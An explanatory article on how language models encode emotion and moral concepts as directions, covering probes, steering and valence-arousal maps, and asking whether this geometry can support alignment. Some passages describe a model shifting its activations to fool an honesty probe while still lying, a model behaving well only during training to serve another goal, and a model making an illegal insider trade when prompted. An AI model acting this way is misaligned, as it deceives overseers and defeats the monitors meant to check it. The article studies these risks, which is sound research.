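# Can the geometry of emotion and moral concepts in AI models support alignment?

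## What does it mean for a concept to have a geometry inside a model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, which differ in regular ways depending on the subject. For example, the numbers for passages about fear differ from those for calm passages, and the numbers for passages about cheating differ from those for passages about fair dealing. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space, find the pattern associated with each concept, and measure the angles and distances between these patterns. Those angles and distances are the concepts' geometry, and they partly resemble the way psychologists arrange human emotions and moral concerns. Some researchers therefore propose using the geometry for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. They would monitor the patterns for warning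 signs, change them while the model runs, or train models so that the patterns govern what the models do.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's basic training task is to predict the next token from those before it (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

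To make a prediction, the model first converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so the vector at the last word of "the dog has died" can carry information about the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

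An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, that list has 2,048 entries at each of 16 layers. In large models, it can have tens of thousands. The list can be treated as a vector with one dimension per entry, and the formulas for length and angle are the same in 2,048 dimensions as in two.

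The individual entries of a vector usually mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the entries but preserves every angle and distance, which is a good reason to describe concepts by angles and distances.

### Finding a concept direction

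The simplest method needs two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. A researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the concept and μ₀ is the average without it. Subtracting μ₀ from μ₁ cancels whatever the two sets of activations have in common. The result, v, is a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which activations differ according to the concept.

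Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, then across all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Some of the resulting vectors still captured things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

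Once a direction exists, a researcher can read a new activation x by projecting it onto the direction:

s = (x · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product x · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A larger s means x lies further along the direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two passages about fear have activations (7, 6) and (3, 6), and two calm passages have (4, 2) and (0, 2). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A fifth passage has the activation (6, 3), which projects to 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0. The fear mean projects to 7.8 and the calm mean to 2.8. The fifth passage is above their midpoint of 5.3, so it falls on the fear side.

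A probe is any simple classifier or projection that reads a concept from activations, so the calculation above is one. Many researchers instead train a classifier that computes w · x + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the labelled examples fall on the correct sides of a boundary, and the weights then serve as the concept direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found directions for six categories of moral concern by training such a probe for each category on moral sentences and matched neutral ones.

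The two methods can classify the same passage differently. In the example, the second entry alone separates the groups (6 for fear, 2 for calm), while the first varies widely within each group. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between the groups therefore uses w = (0, 1), with its boundary at 4. The fifth passage scores 3 and now counts as calm, although both probes sort the original four passages correctly.

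*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging to distinguish the trained probe from the difference of means. The probe is a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means is a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions u and v:

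cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The two fear directions in the example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), are about 37 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.8. In high dimensions, much smaller values can be notable. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.25 is far above chance. However, similarities in how the researchers wrote the example texts could also produce a value that high.

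The angles between probes need not match the angles between the patterns they read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a probe can read one concept cleanly as long as it is nearly at right angles to the patterns of the other concepts, even if the patterns themselves lie close together. A cosine between two of Reblitz-Richardson's trained probes therefore measures something different from a cosine between two of Sofroniew and colleagues' averaged vectors, and comparing the numbers directly would be a mistake.

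With many directions, a table of cosines becomes hard to take in, and researchers turn to principal component analysis. They subtract the mean from a set of vectors, compute the covariance matrix C, which records how the entries vary together, and solve

C u = λ u

Each solution u is a principal component, an axis at right angles to the others, and its λ is the variance of the vectors along that axis. Dividing one λ by the sum of all the λs gives the share of the variance that its axis explains. For the four activations in the example, the first component is about (0.82, 0.57) and explains 81% of the variance. This component differs from the fear direction because the method uses no labels and captures variance from any cause. Applying the method to a set of emotion directions can show whether a few axes, such as valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), account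 for most of the differences between them.

All of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. The idea dates to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the step from "queen" to "king" in a model's word vectors nearly matched the step from "woman" to "man". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports ample evidence that models encode some concepts as directions, but also counterexamples to the claim that they encode all concepts this way. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

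### Steering

Steering means adding or subtracting a concept direction while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the operation as

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

where h is the original activation, w a direction of length 1 and a the strength, as a fraction of the activation's own length. A negative a pushes away from the concept. The later layers then compute from h′ as if the model had produced it. A related operation, ablation, removes the direction altogether by subtracting the activation's projection onto it: h′ = h − (h · w)w.

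Steering can drastically change a model's answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked Claude about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

The choice between filter and pattern matters more for changing activations than for reading them. In the two-dimensional example, adding (3, 4) to the calm activations (4, 2) and (0, 2) gives the two fear activations, (7, 6) and (3, 6). Moving (0, 2) four units along the trained probe's direction gives (0, 6), which the probe classifies as fear even though it lies outside the range of the fear passages' activations.

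Something similar happens in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built both kinds of direction from true and false statements about cities, then used them to try to make Meta's LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the trained probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two had very similar accuracy as probes. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a filter and the difference of means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was.

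### Base models and post-training

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. They first produce a base model by training it only to predict text, most of it written by people. In the second stage, called post-training, they train it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character the model is writing about, and suggest that the model fills in the character from what it learned about people in the first stage.

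A fear or fairness direction in a base model may reflect only how people write about fear or fairness. Reblitz-Richardson studied base models, so the moral directions found there cannot by themselves show how an assistant will act. Sofroniew and colleagues studied a post-trained model, so we can at least ask how the directions found there relate to an assistant's conduct.

### Four claims about a concept

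Suppose a researcher has found a direction for fairness. Any of the following might be true of it, and a case for one is easily mistaken for a case for another:

1. Fairness is decodable: a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The model uses it: the readout, the later part of the computation that turns activations into an answer or action, depends on it.
3. Altering it changes behaviour: steering along the direction makes the model act differently.
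4. It secures behaviour: the model reliably acts fairly because of it.

Decodability is the easiest to test. The researcher tries the probe on examples not used to find it, preferably with different wording and topics, and compares the score with chance. A good score shows that the activations carry information correlated with fairness. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, stresses that a system can fail to use an internal state even when that state holds easily extracted information relevant to the system's goals.

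A researcher has to interfere with a model's computation to show that the model uses the information a probe finds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly recover each position's nesting depth (its correlation with the true depth was 0.67), but ablating that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar result in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where a direction for capitulation carried statistically significant information but removing it had no effect.

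A null result of that kind is weaker than it looks. The model may hold the same information along other directions, and the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that "single-direction ablation is not a necessity test". Sharma and colleagues themselves found signs that attention drew on the geometry they had ablated. Activation patching offers a complementary test. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that call for different answers, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards the first answer:

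r = (patched − second) / (first − second)

Each term is the model's score for the first answer. An r of 1 means the copied activation was enough to restore that answer, and an r of 0 means it made no difference.

Steering tests the claim that altering a concept changes behaviour. The test should include a random direction of equal strength for comparison and a check on how much steering disturbs unrelated text. Successful steering does not establish that the model normally uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark also steered with a direction built from likely and unlikely text, which was poor at identifying true statements across their datasets. Steering with it still scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true, perhaps because the true statements in that test were also the likely ones.

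Enforcing behaviour requires much more. Behaviour is enforced when training or a run-time safeguard makes it hold reliably across situations. Testing for this means trying many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones an adversary has designed to cause failure, and counting the failures. It also means removing the supposed mechanism to see whether the behaviour disappears, since a model might behave well for some other reason. An average shift in behaviour is poor evidence of enforcement. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* tested three directions by removing them. Removing the strongest reduced the rate at which a model switched its answers by 4.8 percentage points, which is a real causal effect but falls far short of enforcement.

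However, a direction does not have to be the only safeguard. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A probe or a steering vector could be one of these, and the test would then apply to the combined system, with and without it.

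## Why might knowing how a concept is encoded help with alignment?

Developers might monitor a concept such as fairness, steer it, train a model to act on it, or make it the model's goal. Each of these four uses requires something different to be true of the model, so evidence for one may give little support to the others.

### Four routes

The most modest use of knowing how a concept is encoded is to detect it as a warning sign. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical detector that activates whenever a model is writing as a villain. That is fine if the user asked for a superhero comic, but if the user asked for help planning a United Nations disarmament conference, the system discards the text and starts again. Such a detector has to catch nearly every case, but it can tolerate some false alarms. It can work even if the model doesn't use the concept, just as a falling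 barometer warns of a storm without causing it. However, the signal has to accompany the problem reliably, including in situations the developers did not foresee.

Steering requires more, because the model's later layers have to respond to the added direction as the developers intend, without much damage to the model's performance on other tasks.

Developers could instead change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that a concept has more influence on its behavior. For instance, they might reward the model for both its answers and a probe's reading of its activations. The benefit could then last without anyone intervening at run time. But training might change only the probe's reading. The activations might shift until an honesty probe no longer detects dishonesty, while the model still gives dishonest answers.

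The most ambitious approach is to find whatever functions as the model's goal and connect it to a concept the model already has. This works only if the model has an accurate concept and a component that selects actions to achieve a goal, and if developers can connect the two.

Emotion concepts mostly suit the more modest routes. A developer might monitor or reduce a model's desperation, but is unlikely to make calm the model's goal. Moral concepts could suit all four routes.

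### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) combined reading, steering and a form of training in one research programme. Its approach comes from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thinking through connections between individual neurons and others through patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. The paper argued that AI researchers could already make progress on safety by studying patterns of activity in models, without first working out which connections produce them.

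The method treats concepts and functions differently. To find a concept such as morality, researchers show the model passages and ask how much of the concept each contains. To find a function such as lying, they have the model perform it and compare its activations with those from a task that does not require it. The difference matters for a monitor meant to warn when a model is lying, because a model can process a lot of text about lying without lying itself.

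By default, the team used no human labels, which kept labellers' biases out. They thought this was important for any concept that models might come to represent better than people do. They applied the approach to power-seeking, emotion, harmlessness and fairness. Their main example was honesty, where they raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes reading and control as two steps of one procedure.

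This programme does not require a theory of what a model's goals are, and it does not explain why a model trained on text would encode something as complicated as human values in a usable form.

### Human values as a natural abstraction

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain everything there is to know about their values and could predict whatever they did, but finding the part that represents those values would be very hard. So a model that predicts people well is useful for alignment only if its encoding of human values is also simple enough to find and use.

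Neural networks encode many things simply. Some have a single neuron, or a direction across a few neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody trained them to pick out trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant to things far from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference at a distance, because noise drowns out their effects. A system with limited capacity benefits from dropping those details and keeping the summary, and systems with quite different designs should learn much the same summary.

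Wentworth argues that evolution's haphazard assembly of human values doesn't make them less natural than trees, which evolution also assembled haphazardly. A useful summary of a person should include what that person values, much as a useful summary of a tree includes how it branches. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple encoding of human values. He has since said that he is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that the values themselves are.

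The model must then act on the encoding. Suppose developers train it on data about what people want. Such data are only ever a proxy, since raters, for example, favour answers that look good to them. But if the data are noisy enough, they may fit human values about as well as they fit the rating process. Since the model already has a simple encoding of human values, using it may be the easiest way to score well. This works only if the data are good enough to single out human values but too poor for the model to learn how the developers collected them, and Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions at once. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the model has the simple encoding.

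Multiplying the two estimates gives

0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

which agrees with the 10% or so that he gave the whole path in the short term. He guessed at half that in the long term. Studies of how models encode moral concepts bear mainly on the 0.7. Even if they raised it to 1, the total would be only 10–20%.

### Retargeting a model's search

Wentworth later proposed a more direct method in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which he summed up as "just retarget the search". The method assumes that models learn natural abstractions and that they choose actions through a general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would find this process and the model's concept of the goal they want it to pursue, then rewire the process to aim at that goal.

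If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose the right goal, which is the problem of outer alignment. Wentworth guesses that a model's concepts can express "user intention" more easily than "human values". He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

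Critics in the discussion below the post doubted that models contain such a search. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches quickly because it has shortcuts specific to winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would become useless. A defender of the proposal answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps in finding a route between any two points. People also take on new goals all the time. The same employee may find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and later ship books abroad by Christmas.

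Studying representation geometry can complete only part of this plan, because a fairness direction supplies a possible target but not the search. The target may also be too vague. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that even if a model has concepts corresponding to what people care about, they could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of fairness might work well for a probe that sorts ordinary examples, but a system searching hard for the fairest possible outcome would be more likely to reach a strange case where the concept is unreliable.

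### Knowing and caring

The classical objection is that a system can know what people value without being motivated by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives background to this objection by describing an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. If a user asks it to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building, it may throw her out. Adding a button for the user to press if they regret the outcome does not help, because a burning beam can kill them before they can press it, and the machine counts an unpressed button as success.

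Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a machine intelligent enough to understand what its user meant would not necessarily act on it. Bensinger's essay on the subject is known for the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger points out that programmers have to write a system's first goals while they still understand human values poorly. Even if the system later understands those values fully, its actions will still follow from the goals they wrote. A MIRI research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this to evolution, noting that people know sex exists because it leads to reproduction but still use contraceptives.

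Here, a system "knows" what people value if it encodes that information and can use it to predict their behavior. It "cares" if it selects actions because they are good by those values.

Models probably acquire accurate knowledge about people more easily than they acquire the intended goal. Training tends to correct false beliefs about people because they produce bad predictions in many different tasks, but a wrong goal need not make any prediction worse. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour, and much of post-training does so. But a system with some other goal might behave well during training because that served its goal, and it would then score as highly as a system with the intended one.

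Developers do not write goals into language models the way Bensinger describes, so the details of his argument fit these models poorly. But the gap can exist in any system whose predictions improve without a matching change in how it selects actions.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most moral questions, and Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument was about what MIRI called value identification, which means obtaining a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that developers can actually use. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values. Value identification requires more than that understanding, because a system that has it might still lie about human values or stay silent, but it does not require the system to care about them. People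 could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer almost as reliable as an average person's. Developers could in principle use its judgements as another system's goal.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He separated specifying an objective from making a system pursue it, and presented both as problems. Barnett concluded that if language models make specification much easier, one part of alignment has turned out easier than MIRI thought. He left open how hard the other part is, and said he was not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

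Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered, in his view, because developers had to get all of it into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which anyone could do before GPT-4 and which did not solve any part of alignment. A defender of Barnett's position replied that a language model could be part of the system making the decision, with access to all the information used in it, whereas a stranger on the telephone would lack that context. The telephone comparison has less force against a moral concept in a model's own activations,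 because the concept is already inside the system that makes the decision. It is still unclear whether the decision depends on the concept.

A more technical reply concerned simplicity. Suppose that training favours the simplest goal among those that would earn a high score. The commenter argued that the complexity that matters is the complexity of a goal given what the model already represents. If K(g | W) is the number of bits it takes to specify a goal g to a system with world model W, a simple version of this assumption gives

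odds of intended goal to rival goal = 2^(K(rival | W) − K(intended | W))

If the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify and a rival takes 20, the odds of the intended goal over the rival are 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 to 1,000. If a richer world model saves 15 bits on each, the odds stay the same because the gap is still 10 bits. On this view, a good encoding of human values helps only if it makes them simpler relative to rivals such as "do whatever earns a high rating".

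Commenters also questioned claims other than Barnett's. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them, since that is a strong claim about its internal structure. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly, in new situations and under much greater pressure to optimise. He said he would change his mind if developers could, without extra filters, build models that users could not trick into breaking their rules.

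Barnett seems right that developers once lacked any usable judge of outcomes and that language models now provide a decent one for everyday cases, but it is less clear whether that judge is good enough. A powerful system searching for outcomes that the judge rates highly could find ones it rates wrongly, and an ordinary list of moral questions might never expose those mistakes. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to require more than human-level moral judgement. That may be fair for a system that answers moral questions, but it is harder to accept for one that searches for whatever scores best on those answers.

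### Recent defences

More recent optimists rely mainly on how models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that developers are largely achieving intent alignment, meaning that models try to do what people intend. He cites an experiment in which a model had the chance to make an illegal insider trade. It did so close to 0% of the time when instructions strongly discouraged the behaviour, and close to 100% of the time when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, and that it did as its developers wished once they made the balance clear.

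The near-100% figure suggests that the model follows instructions closely, including bad ones. That may count as intent alignment, but it is not evidence that a concept of honesty or fairness controls the model's choices.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in further speculative work on alignment. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article calls this confidence premature because some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

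### The argument in premises

Leaving aside who predicted what, the case for aligning a model through its own moral concepts runs roughly as follows:

1. The model encodes what people value, accurately and in a form that developers can find.
2. Developers can make the model's choices depend on that encoding, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
3. What the model encodes is what it ought to pursue.
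4. Therefore, developers can make the model pursue what it ought to pursue.

Premise 1 is empirical. Researchers can test it with probes and measurements of geometry, and less directly with a model's answers to moral questions. The classical objection is that premise 1, even if true, doesn't give much support to premise 2.

Premise 2 is about the model's goals, and how to test it depends partly on what a goal is. If having a goal just means choosing in a certain pattern, researchers can look for the pattern by steering the concept, ablating it and putting the model in new situations. But if a model can have a goal that its behaviour does not reveal, as with a system that behaves well only during training, two models with different goals could pass all the same behavioural tests. Evidence from inside the models would then be especially valuable, because researchers might be able to use it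 to tell the models apart. But the evidence would have to show what the models' choices depend on, since both models might encode human values equally well.

### Is the encoded concept the right target?

Premise 3 would be doubtful even if developers had complete control over a model's goals. A model trained on text learns what people call moral, and people have often been wrong. A moral direction built from the writings of a society that accepted slavery might well have classed helping a slave escape as theft.

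The phrase "human values" is ambiguous. Wentworth argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) that it does not mean the same as "goodness", because people use the two ideas differently and got them from different places. Someone may care a great deal about winning without thinking it good, or call a duty good and have no wish to perform it. A probe trained on sentences labelled "moral" and "immoral" is more likely to find what people call good than what they care about. The phrase can also mean either the values people report when asked or those they would hold after long and careful reflection. Yudkowsky calls an ideal version of the latter "coherent extrapolated volition". Barnett treats it as an aspiration, not a minimum for safety, so he and his critics may sometimes have meant different things by "human values".

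Even with separate directions for care, fairness and loyalty, someone still has to decide which concern should prevail when they conflict. A developer who only wants a warning can leave that decision to a person, but one who wants to give the model a goal has to make it in advance or choose a different kind of target.

One commenter replied to Barnett by recommending targets such as corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) and low impact on the world, and argued that these are missing from the training data because people do not hold them as values. Another commenter objected that people write about them, so a model could still learn the concepts. If so, developers could look for a corrigibility direction as they would for a fairness direction, and they would face the same problem of making the model's choices depend on it.

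## How are emotions arranged inside language models?

Psychologists mapped human emotions long before language models existed, so a researcher who finds a pattern among a model's emotion directions can compare it with ratings that people gave decades ago.

### Valence, arousal and the circle

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) traces the human map of emotion to Charles Osgood's studies in the 1950s, which looked for the main dimensions along which people judge the meanings of words. Two of these, evaluation and activity, correspond roughly to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

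In 1980, the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle with these two dimensions as its axes, a layout known as the circumplex. If an emotion sits at angle θ on a circle of radius 1, then

valence = cos θ and arousal = sin θ

Excitement is pleasant and intense, so it lies near 45° on the circle. Distress is at about 135°, gloom at 225° and relaxation at 315°. Similar emotions are close together, and opposite emotions are on opposite sides.

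The circle leaves out a lot. Anger and fear are close together on it because both are unpleasant and intense, but anger tends to make people confront a threat, while fear tends to make them flee. Some psychologists add a third dimension, dominance, for how much in control a person feels. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Russell himself thought valence and arousal describe a more basic state than emotion, called core affect, which becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and names it. For example, a pleasant, intense state becomes surprise or excitement if the person attributes it to an unexpected gift.

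### The emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues made the most detailed map of emotions in a language model, using generated stories about 171 emotions to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each emotion had 12 stories on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Because all the emotions shared the same topics, subtracting the average across emotions removed most of the topics' effect. The stories also had to convey each emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue, because the instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.

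The team also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half its variance. The main findings held without this step.

Two checks suggest that the vectors capture more than the wording of the stories. The researchers passed each vector directly through the model's last step, which scores the possible next tokens. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely". They also gave the model a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

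The vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. When the team automatically sorted the vectors into ten groups, one group held joy, excitement and elation, another held sadness and grief, and another held anger and hostility.

Principal component analysis then produced a map close to the human one. The first component explains 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. (Hollowell points out that labels elsewhere in the paper give 27% and 14%.) For the 45 emotion words that also appear in a 1977 study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

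These are strong correlations, but the two components together explain only about 41% of the variance, so most of the differences between emotion vectors lie outside the plane where the circle appears. Sofroniew and colleagues found the human-like layout unsurprising and treated it mainly as a sanity check, because they expected that much simpler representations of words might show something similar.

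### Valence is sturdier than arousal

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open base model from Google, with a new set of 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and they correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal at 0.72 and 0.67, respectively. With only 45 words, the 95% confidence interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. Gemma 2 27B had no post-training, so this geometry must come from learning to predict text.

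Hollowell nevertheless counts only valence as replicated. In Gemma, the second component explains 13.4% of the variance and the third 11.6%. When two components explain such similar amounts of variance, small changes in the data can rotate the axes within the plane they share, so arousal may end up on either axis or between them. This seems to happen in Gemma, where the second component matches human arousal ratings consistently only from layer 27 of 46 onwards. Even at the layer Hollowell focused on, the best combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second alone. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that arousal in Claude was a mixture of these components, depending on the layer.

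Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a similar contrast in two smaller models, the Swiss Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal correlations peaked at only 0.17 and 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories, and at 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma had. The two models also encoded valence at different depths. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early and then collapsed. A valence probe placed at the best layer for one model could therefore work poorly in the other.

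### Fitting the axes in Llama and Qwen

Sun and colleagues used ratings to look for arousal in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, rather than relying on it to appear on a component of its own. Their texts came from GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to +1 for valence and for arousal.

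They then found the main principal components of the 27 emotion vectors and looked for a weighted combination of them that matched the ratings. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights β that minimise

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z contains each emotion's position along the components, and y contains its ratings. The first term measures how far the combination is from the ratings, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. The researchers fitted valence and arousal separately, then adjusted the two resulting axes to be at right angles.

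In Llama, positions along the fitted valence axis had a correlation of 0.97 with the model's own ratings, and positions along the fitted arousal axis had a correlation of 0.87. Without fitting, the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, and the best single component for arousal reached 0.54. With human ratings instead of the model's own, the arousal correlation rose to 0.95.

The correlation of 0.87 is less impressive than it would be for a component found without any ratings, because this regression was fitted to the ratings. With 27 emotions, a regression on ten components with no penalty would on average explain 10/26, or 38%, of the variance in random ratings, a correlation of about 0.6. The penalty used here reduces this problem but does not remove it.

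It is fairer to test the axes on material that wasn't used to fit them. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words, one at a time, onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's arousal ratings. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack. That is plausible, since "surprise" could describe a mild reaction or an overwhelming one. But the arousal axis is still much less useful as a general-purpose probe than the figure of 0.87 implies.

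The table gives the highest correlation that each study reports for a single component, before any fitting. The figures for Llama use the model's own ratings, and the others use human ratings.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B (at the main layer) | 0.72 | 0.67 | Hollowell |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | van der Ben and colleagues |
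| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.54 | Sun and colleagues |

The number of emotions explains much of the gap between Llama and the larger studies. When Hollowell repeated the Gemma analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two-thirds of the sets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. With fitting, Gemma's arousal correlation was 0.89, close to Llama's 0.87. These models seem to encode arousal, but not reliably on its own axis.

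### A circle, a V or something with more dimensions

Sun and colleagues found that the emotions lay roughly in a circle on their two fitted axes. They fitted a circle to the points and measured its "circularity", the average distance of the points from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would have an infinite score, and points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76. Llama's emotions therefore form a loose ring, while Qwen3-14B's surround a centre without much of a hole in the middle.

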